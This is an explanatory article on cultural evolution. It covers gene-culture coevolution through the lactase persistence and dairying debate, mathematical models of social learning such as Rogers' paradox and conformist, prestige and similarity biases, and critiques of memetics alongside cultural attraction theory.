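# Cultural evolution and the transmission of norms and values

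## What does it mean to say that culture evolves alongside genes?

Cultural evolution is the change over time in the skills, customs, beliefs, norms and values that people learn from one another. The term also refers to the study of this change, a field between anthropology, psychology and evolutionary biology. Researchers ask how humans came to learn so much from each other, why some practices spread while others die out, and how those practices have affected human genes. Genes and culture pass down the generations by different routes, and each can affect how the other changes.

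### The basic terms

In this field, culture means information that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning, and that affects their behaviour. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson defined it in similar terms in 2005, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats their definition as typical. On this definition, culture is held mainly by individuals. Knowing how to make a Cornish pasty is a piece of culture, and "Cornish culture" is only a summary of what many people in Cornwall know and do. Artefacts such as cookery books can also store some of this information.

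A cultural variant is one version of an idea, practice, norm or skill that can differ between people. For example, taking shoes off at the front door and keeping them on are two variants. Social learning is learning influenced by other people or their products. A child who leaves her shoes on the mat because she sees her parents do it has learned socially. If she finds out on her own that wet boots ruin a carpet, she has learned individually, although the distinction is blurred because other people made the boots and the carpet.

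A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, such as taking off their shoes indoors on a street where nearly everyone does so. An injunctive norm is what they think people ought to do. The street has one about shoes if neighbours also believe that a guest should take them off, and think less of one who refuses. The two kinds of norm can differ, as when most drivers on a road go a little over the speed limit while agreeing that one shouldn't. A value is broader than either. It is a lasting standard by which a person judges outcomes or conduct as good or bad. Respect for other people's homes is a value, and it might lead the same guest to remove her shoes in one house, keep them on in another and wipe up a spill in both.

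### Why call it evolution?

Darwin's argument for natural selection has three ingredients: organisms differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some kinds leave more descendants than others (differential spread). The argument doesn't depend on DNA, which Darwin knew nothing about. Children also come to resemble their parents by learning skills from them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument works just as well for that kind of resemblance. Bread recipes, for example, can be said to evolve because they differ between kitchens, cooks learn them from other cooks, and some spread to many more kitchens than others. Evolution in this sense doesn't imply improvement, and it doesn't require units of culture that copy themselves as genes do, the "memes" that the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976.

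Culture resembles genes least in how it is inherited. A child receives genes from exactly two parents at conception, but a person can acquire culture from any number of people. The philosopher William Wimsatt emphasized this difference: one person may come to believe in God through a single preacher, another through both parents, and a third through living among hundreds of believers. Mendel's laws describe discrete units handed down in a regular way, so there is little reason to expect close counterparts to them in culture.

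People also keep learning all their lives. What they learn early affects what they accept later, and, unlike a gene, a cultural variant can be dropped by someone who once held it. A home cook may try hundreds of recipes and keep a dozen. A recipe can therefore become common because people keep using it, even if they teach it no more often than its rivals.

People can also change culture deliberately, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. For example, a baker who finds her loaf too dense can change the flour and teach others the new recipe.

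Finally, cultural variants pass between friends and colleagues, and from the young to the old. Researchers call transmission between peers "horizontal" and transmission from parent to child "vertical". Horizontal transmission can spread a practice through a population in a few years, whereas a gene spreads only through births. It also allows a practice that lowers the number of children people raise to spread if enough people pick it up from their friends, even though a gene with the same effect tends to disappear.

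### From ladders of progress to population models

Darwin himself applied natural selection to culture. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he cited the linguist Max Müller's remark that words and grammatical forms struggle for life within each language, and that the shorter and easier ones keep winning. Darwin insisted that this was literally natural selection.

Most nineteenth-century writers on the evolution of culture meant something quite different by it. Herbert Spencer and Lewis Henry Morgan placed all societies on a single scale of progress. Morgan's *Ancient Society* (1877) had seven stages, from "lower savagery" to civilization, although he could give no example of the lowest. From the end of the century, anthropologists, prominently Franz Boas, turned against such schemes for good reasons. The schemes assumed that western Europe and the United States belonged at the top, which many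 saw as racist. Much of the evidence came second-hand from explorers and missionaries, and societies do not all change in the same direction. For decades afterwards, most social scientists avoided biological ideas.

The modern field shares little with those ladders except the word "evolution". Two books founded it, one by the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the mathematical biologist Marcus Feldman in 1981, and the other by Boyd and Richerson in 1985. Both pairs borrowed a method from population genetics. The modeller writes down a rule for how individuals acquire variants, then calculates how that rule changes each variant's share of the population. The rule need not resemble genetic inheritance. Later models have allowed for mistakes in learning, many cultural parents, and people who acquire their culture piece by piece.

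Dual-inheritance theory, which grew out of this work, holds that two interacting systems of inheritance, genes and culture, shape human behaviour. Its proponents hold that natural selection on genes produced the abilities that let people learn from each other, along with some leanings in whom and what they copy, but that socially learned variants then spread by dynamics of their own, which nobody could predict from the genes. These variants can even reduce genetic fitness. For example, some theorists explain the fall in birth rates in industrial societies by supposing that people who forgo children gain influence and that others then copy them.

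Cultural evolution theorists also hold that culture changes the conditions under which selection acts on genes. Gene-culture coevolution is change in which a cultural practice alters selection on genes, or genes alter which practices spread. This is probably the easiest part of the theory to test, because selection leaves traces in DNA. It is also fairly independent of the rest of the theory. Some critics deny that culture has any real counterpart to natural selection, but a practice can alter selection on genes however it spread, as long as people keep it up for enough generations.

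### Dairying and the lactase gene

The standard example is milk. Lactase is the enzyme in the small intestine that splits lactose, the main sugar in milk, into two simpler sugars the body can absorb. Humans, like other mammals, normally make much less lactase after weaning. Undigested lactose then passes into the large bowel, where bacteria ferment it, which can cause cramps, bloating or diarrhoea. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* estimates that roughly a third of people today keep making lactase as adults, a trait biologists call lactase persistence.

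In Europe, lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood, comes mainly from a change in a single DNA letter about 14,000 letters away from the lactase gene. One copy of the variant, from either parent, is enough. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* lists four other nearby variants associated with the trait in Arab and African populations. The same ability arose several times in different herding peoples, which hints that something about herding favoured it.

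In the textbook account, people domesticated cattle, sheep and goats, and milk became available to adults. Those who could digest it were better fed and raised more children, so the genetic variant behind this ability spread. Its spread made dairying more worthwhile, which strengthened selection for the variant. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) started from the natural premise that the trait would hardly help anyone without a supply of fresh milk. If the account is right, milk use and the variant should have risen roughly together.

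The genetic evidence for strong selection is good. Burger, Link and colleagues (2020), in *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, studied 14 people who died around 3,200 years ago on a battlefield by the river Tollense in northern Germany. About 7% of their copies of the relevant stretch of DNA carried the variant for lactase persistence. In a modern sample of people with northern and western European ancestry, 144 of 192 copies (75%) carried it. From this change the researchers estimated a selection coefficient, *s*, of about 0.06, which means that people with two copies of the variant would have left about 6% more surviving offspring per generation than people with none.

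A rough calculation shows how such a small edge could do so much. In the simpler of the models that Burger and colleagues used, one copy gives half the advantage of two, so the odds of finding the variant (its share divided by the share of the alternative) grow by about 3% a generation:

odds after *t* generations ≈ starting odds × 1.03^*t*

The starting odds are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. About 130 generations separate the battle from today, and 1.03 to the power of 130 is about 47. Multiplying the starting odds by 47 gives roughly 3.5, which is a share of 78%, close to the 75% observed.

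The same arithmetic explains why a favoured variant can stay very rare for a long time. At this rate, it takes more than 130 generations, or over three thousand years, to rise from one copy in a thousand to one in twenty. So the near-absence of the variant among early farmers does not prove that selection had yet to begin.

The strength of selection is much less certain. The Tollense figure comes from only fourteen people, and its credible interval runs from about 1% to 24%. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) gives a selection coefficient of 0.019, with the rise starting about 6,000 years ago. Researchers also disagree about where the variant came from. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* (2024) treats it as absent from Europe until herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas arrived in the Bronze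 Age. Burger and colleagues tested 37 people from eastern Europe and that steppe and found no copies, which makes a large steppe contribution look doubtful. The coevolution argument depends less on where the variant arose than on its timing relative to milk use.

Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues (2022) investigated that timing in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They collected chemical analyses of 6,899 animal-fat residues from pottery at 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500. The carbon isotopes in a residue show whether the fat came from the milk of cattle, sheep or goats. In most of Europe, people used milk widely from the arrival of farming, with Greece a puzzling exception. The earliest known carrier of the variant lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC. So Europeans used milk for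 thousands of years even though most of them could not digest lactose as adults.

Next the team tested whether the amount of milk people used explained the variant's rise. They compared a model in which selection was stronger at times and places with more milk fat in the pots with one in which selection was constant. The milk model was no better at predicting the ancient DNA. This is the most damaging result for the textbook account, though milk fat in pots is an imperfect guide to how much fresh milk people drank.

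They also looked for the supposed benefit in living people. The UK Biobank, a large British health study, holds genetic data and questionnaires for several hundred thousand volunteers. Of those without the persistence variant, 92% drank cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The variant had almost no association with mortality, number of children, bone density or vitamin D. Well-fed modern Britons are a poor proxy for Neolithic farmers, but the result shows that lacking the variant is no great handicap in good conditions. Similarly, few people in China have the variant, yet milk consumption there has increased more than 25-fold in five decades.

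Even if milk is nearly harmless to healthy adults who can't digest lactose, it may have been dangerous to unhealthy ones. Evershed and colleagues proposed two ways this could have driven selection for the ability to digest lactose in adulthood. Under their "crisis mechanism", people fell back on fresh milk when harvests failed, and diarrhoea that would have been a nuisance in a normal year killed the severely malnourished. Under the "chronic mechanism", denser settlement and closeness to animals spread infections, and the loss of fluid from undigested lactose made these more deadly. The team used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease, estimating both from more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection varied with the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable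 if it varied with settlement density.

Those large ratios deserve some caution because they rest on 98 copies of the variant among 3,057 examined, and on proxies only distantly related to actual deaths. In the same test, a model in which selection varied with sunlight also fit better than one with constant selection. This is weak evidence for an older idea that milk helped people in the dark north absorb calcium, since many other things vary with latitude. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* (2022) lends the idea some further support, reporting signs of selection in the same period on genes connected with vitamin D.

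Curtis (2023), in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, objects that the debate has focused on the harm of undigested lactose and overlooked its food value. A litre of cow's milk contains about 297 calories in fat and 212 in lactose. Leaving protein aside, a person who can digest lactose gets up to 70% more energy from the same milk than a person who can't, or perhaps half that gain if gut bacteria recover some of the energy for people who can't. The paper is a short opinion piece with no new data, but its point seems strong. Extra calories would matter most in a famine, so Curtis's explanation fits the link with population swings about as well as fatal diarrhoea does.

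South Asia produces more dairy than any other region, yet only about 7% of people in South India, and about 45% in North India and Pakistan, have lactase persistence, according to a preprint by Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. Across some 8,000 genomes, the share of ancestry from steppe herders accounted for nearly all of this variation, with no need to assume local selection. The exceptions were the Toda of South India and the Gujjar of Pakistan, the only two herding peoples in the data. About 90% of each have the trait, a frequency that chance alone almost never produced in simulations of their population histories.

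Kerdoncuff and colleagues suggest that fermentation explains the contrast. Turning milk into yogurt or cheese removes much of its lactose, so a population that ferments its milk can live on dairy without the gene. On this view, drinking fresh milk created selection for the gene, and fermenting milk weakened it. This remains a conjecture because they have no measurements of how much fresh and fermented milk each group consumed. But the Toda and Gujjar probably faced much the same famines and diseases as their neighbours, so famine and disease seem unlikely to explain the contrast without some difference in diet.

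Lactase persistence remains a sound example of gene-culture coevolution, since it is very hard to see why the genetic variant would have spread without dairying. But the simple feedback loop, in which milk use spread the variant and the variant in turn increased milk use, is now poorly supported. Why the variant was advantageous is still unresolved, and the reason may have differed between places.

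### Less secure cases

There is much less evidence for other proposed cases, the best known of which is cooking. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that *Homo erectus* controlled fire by about 1.8 million years ago. Cooked food yields more energy and needs less chewing and digestion, so selection could have favoured smaller teeth and guts and freed energy for a larger brain. Teeth did shrink at about the right time. But there is no clear archaeological evidence of controlled fire from that early, and brains seem to have begun growing before cooking could have helped. Critics think that eating more meat and slicing food before eating it might account for the smaller teeth and jaws. People presumably learned from each other how to make and use stone blades too, so the critics' explanation would also be a case of gene-culture coevolution.

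Some theorists go further and argue that culture also changed human feet, shoulders, throats and hands. The boldest proposal is that, as useful know-how built up, selection favoured brains that were better at acquiring it from others. Dual-inheritance theory more or less depends on something like this being true. But the lactase case is persuasive because researchers could date milk use from pots and the genetic variant from bones, then compare the two. They can't make the same comparison for ways of learning, which leave no residue on pots.

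## When does copying pay, and whom do people copy?

Ways of learning leave no archaeological traces, so researchers study them mainly with mathematical models and experiments. The models start from the question of whether copying other people is worthwhile at all. Copying spares a person the effort and danger of finding things out alone. But it only works if somebody else has found out something useful, and as more people copy, fewer try to find things out for themselves.

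### From one learner to a population

The custom of removing shoes at the front door can show how the models borrowed from population genetics work. Let *p* be the share of people who remove them. Suppose each member of the next generation picks one older person at random and does what that person does. The chance of picking someone who removes their shoes is *p*, so the expected share in the next generation, *p′*, is the same as before:

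*p′* = *p*

Researchers call this unbiased transmission. It has no tendency to make either variant more common, however popular one of them already is.

Now suppose that one variant has some appeal of its own, perhaps because shoeless houses are visibly cleaner. *Model 3*, part of an online tutorial on these models, calls this a direct or content bias. People each meet one randomly chosen person, and if that person has the appealing variant, they adopt it with probability *s*. The only people who can switch to it are the 1 − *p* who lack it, and their chance of meeting someone who has it is *p*. So:

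*p′* = *p* + *s* *p*(1 − *p*)

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the variant is very rare or very common, and largest when half the population has it. The variant therefore spreads slowly at first, speeds up, and then slows down as fewer people are left to convert.

Equations like these describe the average outcome in a very large population. An agent-based simulation instead represents each person separately in a computer program, applies the learning rule to each one, and counts the results, which lets it include the effects of chance. In a village of 100 people where 60 remove their shoes, one round of random copying typically moves that number up or down by about five, and after enough rounds one variant disappears by chance alone. A simulation can also give people different locations, memories or learning rules, which soon become unmanageable in equations.

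A complicated simulation can be nearly as hard to understand as a real society. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a trade-off between explanatory clarity and predictive specificity, and most of the models that follow are built mainly for clarity. They can establish whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but experiments and fieldwork are needed to test whether people actually learn that way.

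### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) used a simple model to argue against the idea that copying must make a population better off. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, whose world is always in one of two states, with a different behaviour suited to each. In his worked example, a snerdwump with the right behaviour has a fitness of 2 and one with the wrong behaviour 0, before subtracting any fitness lost to learning.

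Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They always discover the right behaviour, but the effort reduces their fitness by 0.9, to a constant 1.1. The others are social learners. They copy a random member of the previous generation, and the copying itself doesn't reduce their fitness. In each generation there is an 80% chance of an upheaval, after which the world is equally likely to be in either state.

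When social learners are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, whose behaviour was right one generation ago. That behaviour is still right if there has been no upheaval since, and right half the time if there has, so social learners are right 60% of the time overall. This gives them an average fitness of 1.2, so they leave more offspring than individual learners and become more common.

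As social learners become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would have checked the state of the world for many generations. The copied behaviour would be no better than a coin toss, with a fitness of 1.0.

Somewhere in between, the advantage vanishes. Let *q* be the share of social learners and *u* the chance of an upheaval. With free copying and the fitness values above, Rogers' formula for the fitness of a social learner becomes:

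1 + (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *q*(1 − *u*))

With *u* at 0.8, this equals 1.1 when about 56% of the population are social learners. Selection stops increasing their share at that point, because individual learners would do better if it rose further. Copying spreads because it takes less effort than individual learning, but everyone's fitness ends up at 1.1, the same as if nobody copied.

A more stable environment doesn't raise average fitness for long. If the chance of environmental change is only 20%, the first social learners have a large advantage, with a fitness of 1.8. They multiply until they make up 97% of the population, by which point the advantage is gone and average fitness is back to 1.1. *Chapter 8 Rogers’ Paradox* repeats the exercise as an agent-based simulation with 1,000 individuals. The share of social learners swings widely within each run, and average fitness sometimes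 rises above that of a population of individual learners and sometimes falls far below it. Copying leaves the population clearly better off only when the environment never changes.

Rogers was arguing against some sociobiologists, who reasoned that since natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must on average increase fitness. His snerdwump model shows that this doesn't follow. Rogers allowed that human culture may still be useful, but if it is, the reason must be something the model leaves out.

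One obvious omission is that a snerdwump never notices whether what it copied works. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed a learner who copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. If everyone learned this way, everyone would end up with the right behaviour. Using Rogers' numbers, what they copied would be wrong 40% of the time, so individual learning, which lowers fitness by 0.9, would lower it by only 0.36 on average. Fitness would be 1.64 instead of 1.1, minus whatever is lost by checking. A pure copier in such a population would get 1.2, so pure copying could not take over unless checking lowered fitness by more than 0.44.

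Copying benefits a population when it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, rather than just letting some people avoid it. Boyd and Richerson made this point with their own models. I suspect few real learners are as uncritical as a snerdwump, so the paradox is probably not a serious puzzle about human culture as a whole.

This escape from Rogers' worry depends on people being able to tell whether something works. They can tell within a day whether a fish trap works, but a rule about whom to marry may take a lifetime to judge, and even then the answer is unclear. So the worry applies more strongly to norms and values than to tools.

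### The social learning strategies tournament

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, invited anyone to submit a learning strategy to a computer tournament with a cash prize. They received 104 entries. The simulated agents could acquire up to 100 behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. On each turn an agent could try to discover a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only using a behaviour earned a payoff, so agents gave up a possible payoff whenever they spent a turn learning.

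In the tournament reported in *Why Copy Others?*, the successful strategies relied heavily on copying, even when learning alone took no more time. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information. Most theory at the time had predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would do best.

Copying did well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Anyone watching them therefore saw a selection of good behaviours, whereas an agent that experimented got a random one. Snerdwumps do not filter their behaviour this way, because each knows only one behaviour and performs it whether or not it works.

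The tournament doesn't fully resolve Rogers' worry, because it scored strategies against their rivals, and a strategy can win that way by copying what others discover. Rendell and colleagues noted that heavy copiers could invade a population that mixed copying with individual learning and lower its average fitness.

Real people, by contrast, seem to copy too little. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found people in laboratories copying less than would maximize their payoffs. As its title indicates, how much people copy also varies between cultures, so a tendency measured in one country may not hold for humans in general.

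### Following the majority

One simple refinement of copying a random person is to look at what most people do. Conformist transmission means adopting the majority variant with a probability higher than its share of the population. If 70% of people remove their shoes, a newcomer has a 70% chance of doing so under unbiased copying, whereas a conformist's chance might be 80%.

*Model 5* builds the rule from a learner who observes three people. If all three have the same variant, the learner adopts it. If two of the three have variant A, the probability of adopting A is 2/3 + *D*/3, and if only one has it, the probability is 1/3 − *D*/3. The number *D* measures the strength of conformity. At 0 the learner copies at random, and at 1 the learner always follows the majority of the three. Weighting each case by how often it arises gives the standard equation:

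*p′* = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor, 2*p* − 1, is positive when more than half the population has the variant and negative when fewer do. Conformity therefore makes common variants more common and rare ones rarer.

In *Model 4*, copying is payoff-biased, meaning that learners choose whom to copy by how successful people are. If success depends only on which variant someone has, the better variant spreads roughly according to the content-bias equation, with *s* now standing for its payoff advantage. The table shows the expected share of people with a variant when *D* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2.

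| Generation | Unbiased, from 0.40 | Conformist, from 0.60 | Conformist, from 0.40 | Payoff-biased, from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

Two conformist villages with the same climate and needs can thus end up with opposite customs because slightly more than half of the people in one village initially followed a given custom, and slightly less than half did in the other. Payoff bias would lead both villages to the better custom. Theorists of norms are so interested in conformity because it can keep neighbouring groups different even when people move between them. It can also keep a common variant common when individuals make mistakes in copying it.

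Conformity helps when most people are likely to be right. If three people each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time, and a learner would do better to copy one of them at random. The gain from conformity shrinks if the three have copied each other, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

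Conformity particularly hinders new ideas. When a variant is very rare, conformity shrinks its share by a fraction *D* each generation, while payoff bias increases it by a fraction *s*. When both act together, a rare improvement spreads only if *s* is greater than *D*. With the values in the table, it would die out.

### Do people conform in this sense?

The most famous experiments on conformity measured whether people would publicly agree with a group, regardless of whether they believed it was right. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors in roughly a third of these trials, and about a quarter of participants never did. Participants made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately, which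 suggests that many had complied in public without changing their minds.

Compliance of this kind can matter a great deal for norms, but it isn't evidence for conformist transmission, because a person who says the wrong line to avoid embarrassment has not learned anything to pass on. Asch's results also don't show whether people are disproportionately likely to copy a majority. Everyone his participants heard gave the same answer, so even an unbiased copier would have adopted it every time. The participants agreed a third of the time, which shows that they trusted their own eyes more than the group.

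A proper test of conformity has to vary the size of the majority and remove other sources of information. Charles Efferson and colleagues ran one in 2008. Some players chose repeatedly between two technologies and learned how much they had earned. The payoffs were random, but one technology was better on average. Other players saw only how many of the first group had chosen each technology. They would have earned the most by conforming. Many did conform, but a substantial minority largely ignored the first group's choices.

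People may ignore a profitable rule because conformity is learned rather than a fixed instinct. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* notes that researchers have documented at least 26 strategies for learning from others, and argues that ordinary learning from reward can produce many of them. On this account, people who have done well by following the crowd learn to follow it, while others learn to watch successful individuals or to rely on themselves. That would explain why people differ so much, and why the same person might conform about restaurants but not about politics.

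Some evidence also comes from children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Harris and Corriveau, who argue that young children prefer to trust people who conform to their culture. But preferring a typical teacher is different from copying the majority disproportionately, and the philosopher Tim Lewens has questioned whether the theoretical and experimental case for conformist bias is as strong as it first appears. It seems safest to say that some people are conformist learners in some situations. Models that give everyone in a population the same positive *D* assume considerably more.

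### Prestige

Prestige bias means preferring to learn from people others defer to. The argument for it is that skill is often hard to judge directly. A novice may not know what makes a good yam grower, but can easily see whom other growers listen to.

The best-known field evidence comes from Fiji, where Joseph Henrich and James Broesch (2011) studied whom villagers would go to for advice. Villagers were more likely to go to someone for fishing advice if others regarded that person as successful at growing yams. Henrich and Broesch took this as a sign that prestige carries over from one skill to another. The finding is suggestive, but a good yam grower may also know a lot about fishing, and people may not follow the advice they ask for. The philosopher Azita Chellappoo has argued that the overall case for prestige bias is weaker than its supporters suppose.

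In *Prestige and gender role ideology*, Ishungisa, Kilgallen and colleagues (2025) studied values rather than skills. They held nine focus groups with 72 men aged 18 to 30 in a fast-growing town in north-western Tanzania, and the first author also joined in local events. The young men described two kinds of influential people, elders and men from the nearby city. They owed respect to all elders and greeted them with a special word, *shikamoo*. They respected city men only if they had education, a good job and money, and remarked that many city men were struggling just as they themselves were.

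The young men generally saw elders as opposed to women's empowerment and successful city men as supportive of it, with exceptions on both sides. One exception was that they thought elders were more willing than other men to let their wives travel far to see family. So urbanization had given them a second set of prestigious people with different views about women. The study recorded what the young men thought these people believed, but not whether the young men adopted those beliefs.

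Two details complicate the usual account of prestige. Both elders and city men could penalize people who disagreed with them, so it was hard to separate admiration from fear. Participants also said that city men helped with cooking and washing but didn't want this widely known, and prestige is unlikely to spread habits that prestigious people hide.

Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured copying directly. They recruited 800 people online and put them in groups of ten. Participants saw 80 dots for one second and judged whether more were blue or yellow. The split was always 42 to 38. After ten rounds alone, they played 40 rounds in which they first made their own judgement and then had to copy a group member. A table showed how often each member had been copied so far, the study's measure of prestige.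 It also showed how accurate each had been over the last one, three, five or ten rounds, depending on the group. Correct answers earned money.

The central result is an estimate of prestige sensitivity, an exponent for how steeply influence rises with prestige. With an exponent of 1, someone copied twice as often as another person gets twice the weight. The estimate was 2.76, so twice the prestige brings nearly seven times the weight. Influence within the groups became very unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, where 0 means that everyone has equal prestige and 1 means that one person has all of it.

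Participants relied on prestige most when they had little other information. When they could see accuracy from only one round, they gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy. With ten rounds, they gave it 0.40 times as much. Relying on prestige when other information is scarce is sensible up to a point, but that was also when prestige was least reliable. It was only weakly related to skill, and several unskilled participants became influential.

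Morgan and colleagues then let prestige sensitivity evolve in a simulation of a similar task. Over 5,000 generations it settled at around 3, close to the human figure, and they conclude that human prestige sensitivity is plausibly an evolved adaptation. The match is impressive, but it would also arise if participants had learned from ordinary experience how much attention to pay to popular people. The simulation also wrongly predicted that people would always give more weight to prestige than to accuracy. They did so only when accuracy information was poorest.

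The paper also suggests that prestige produced hierarchies among prehistoric foragers without coercion. This is a large extrapolation from a game with coloured dots in which everyone had to copy someone. Many foragers also try to limit prestige. The Ju/'hoansi, for instance, insult the meat their hunters bring home. The experiment does show that unequal influence can arise quickly among strangers who have no power over each other.

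### People like oneself

Researchers who model payoff and prestige bias usually assume that what works for one person works for everyone. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, dropped that assumption. In their example, confidently questioning an authority figure in parts of the United States might get a wealthy white man out of a speeding ticket but get a poor member of a minority arrested.

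Their simulated population contained two groups living side by side, each with its own best behaviour. Individuals carried visible markers, like an accent or a style of dress, that were more or less reliable signs of group membership. They could learn by trial and error, which was imprecise, or from members of the previous generation. Both their reliance on social learning and their tendency to ignore anyone with a different marker could evolve.

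When both groups needed the same behaviour, social learning evolved whenever individual learning was error-prone. As the groups' needs diverged, selection acted against copying people at random, especially in the smaller group, whose members mostly met people from the larger one. If markers were reliable, individuals evolved to ignore the other group, and social learning became worthwhile again. The majority benefited more, because minority members who ignored outsiders often had few people left to learn from.

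Conformity (copying the majority) and payoff bias (copying the most successful people) were poor substitutes for knowing whom to copy. When the groups had different needs, conformity gave members of the minority no advantage over copying at random. If one group adapted first, payoff bias could lead members of the other to copy its high earners and acquire behaviour that didn't work for them, and the lagging group could remain dependent on error-prone individual learning.

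*A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* adds that the benefit has a limit. In a mixed population, what people learn from each other can become only as accurate as the link between markers and correct behaviour allows.

There is good evidence that people favour teachers who are similar to them. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla cite studies in which children typically preferred to learn from people of their own gender and from those with a familiar accent. The simulations offer one reason this preference might persist, but people may also listen to their own group because they trust its motives or fear their friends' disapproval. These explanations can be tested against each other, because people who are simply looking for useful information should stop caring about accent in areas where it reveals nothing about what will work for them.

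### The pull of content

Some ideas spread because of what they contain, regardless of who holds them or how common they are. In a 2001 study, Chip Heath and colleagues wrote versions of the same urban legends that differed in how disgusting they were, and people said they would rather pass on the most disgusting ones. The researchers also found that legends with more disgusting elements, such as someone eating contaminated food, appeared on more urban legend websites. Other experiments have found a similar preference for passing on information about threats.

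A plausible explanation is that missing a real warning about poison or danger is usually worse than believing a false one. But people also tell disgusting stories because they are entertaining, and the website evidence comes from people who collect strange stories for fun. Their taste for disgust needn't mean that disgust helps moral rules or medical beliefs spread. It does mean that an idea can become common without being useful or having admired supporters, and a learner who simply follows the majority can't detect this.

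## Are ideas copied, or rebuilt in each mind?

In most models of biased copying, a learner ends up with the same variant as the person they copied. This is a reasonable simplification for a custom like taking off one's shoes. But people who learn a recipe, a story or a religious belief have to work out much of it for themselves, and their version may differ from their teacher's. If their changes tend to go in the same direction, a variant could become common even though nobody preferred to copy it.

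### Memes and their critics

Dawkins proposed memes because he thought evolution requires replicators, things that make faithful copies of themselves, as genes do. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when admirers of the idea describe memes as selfish, as if people were merely their hosts, which they often do, this is only a way of talking. For example, instead of calling a scientific hypothesis a successful meme, one can say that scientists accepted it because it was simple and made good predictions.

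Memetics, the study of culture as a population of memes, became popular with the public but never established itself among scientists. One objection is that people don't copy accurately enough. Someone who enjoys a slice of Victoria sponge and bakes one at home makes a similar cake without copying the recipe, and will probably use a different one. They may already know a recipe, in which case the slice only reminded them to use it.

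Memes also lack clear lines of descent, since a person can acquire a single belief from many people. Even when a potter learns from only one other potter, it is unclear what the replicator is. An accidental change to the plan for a pot, the movements that shape it or the finished pot could reappear in the next potter's work. The replicator is clearer in genetic inheritance, because changes to the body don't normally alter the genes that parents pass on.

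Some critics doubt that culture divides into units. The anthropologist Adam Kuper objected that an idea about God cannot be separated from the other ideas of the religion it belongs to. Defenders of memes reply that genes depend on their context too, because the same stretch of DNA can have different effects in different organisms. This seems a fair answer to Kuper, but it doesn't address the objection that ideas are copied inaccurately.

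The philosopher Daniel Dennett has offered two replies to the problem of inaccurate copying. He sometimes treats memes loosely, as ways of doing or making something that people pick up by perception. The results then need only resemble each other, for whatever reason. This keeps the word "meme" but gives up much of Dawkins's explanation that cultural items resemble each other because they are copies. Dennett's other reply is that some cultural items are replicators even if many aren't. This is more promising, because researchers can then ask which items people copy closely and whether those items evolve differently from the rest.

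### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that copying usually doesn't explain why culture is stable. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes will probably write the correct spelling. If note-taking worked like DNA replication, she would copy the error and pass it on to everyone who learned from her notes. The correct spelling survives because students know how to spell and correct the word as they write it.

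Cultural attraction is the tendency of variants to change towards certain forms, called attractors, because people reconstruct what they learn in similar ways. For example, a child learning the word "red" hears people apply it to many shades. Human colour vision makes one region of red stand out, so she settles on that region rather than on the first shade or the average of them all. Other children have much the same colour vision, so they settle on much the same meaning. No region stands out in this way for "crimson", and people differ more over what it means.

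An attractor is different from an attractive idea. People may find a joke delightful and still forget it, while a dull solution to an engineering problem may keep reappearing because it is one of the few that work. The cause can lie in perception, memory, existing customs or the physical environment. Fishermen, for instance, adapt their hooks to the fish available locally. Claidière and colleagues are clear that calling something an attractor only describes where variants tend to go. An explanation has to identify what draws them there, since any common practice could be called an attractor.

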